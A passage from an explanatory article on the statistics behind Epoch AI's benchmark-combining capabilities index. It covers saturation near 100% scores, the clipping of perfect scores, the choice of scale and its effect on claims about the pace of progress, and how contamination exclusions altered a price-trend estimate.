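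Scores near 100% cause a different problem because they make it hard to tell stronger models apart. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. By the formula, a model with a capability of 174 should score 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, where no later model could do visibly better. A toy calculation in *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates a model's capability at 161.6, give or take 0.75, if it scores 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, and at 176, give or take 4, if it scores 95%.

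A perfect score is an even bigger problem, because the formula would need infinite capability to produce it. Epoch AI therefore replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% considered alone puts a model 69 points above the test's difficulty, whereas 99% would put it 46 points above. The full calculation reduces this effect by also weighing the model's other scores, but Tim H (2026) criticises the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model also qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so Epoch AI has to keep adding hard tests to rate the newest models.

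The assumption with the most effect on claims about the *pace* of progress concerns the scale itself. Epoch AI describes it as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The data can't confirm this. Define a new scale on which capability is *c* = e^(*C*/10) and difficulty is *d* = e^(*D*/10). The expected score becomes

$$\frac{c^{10\alpha}}{c^{10\alpha}+d^{10\alpha}}$$

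which gives exactly the same prediction for every model on every test. But a model family that gains ten points a year on the first scale multiplies its capability by 2.7 each year on the second. The same scores therefore fit steady progress and exponential progress equally well. Both scales agree on which models are better, and on whether models have improved.

Even when the ranking of models is stable, errors in the spacing between them can make an estimated rate of change badly wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores and a similar statistical model to estimate how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for quality. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (the agreement was 0.998), but it changed the estimated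 rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate.

Epoch AI describes its work, which Google DeepMind funded and helped carry out, as an early attempt at joining benchmarks together. Developers could link benchmarks better by running a few old models on every new test. This works only while the new tests are not too hard for the old models, because a model that scores 0% on all of them provides as little information as one that scores 100%.
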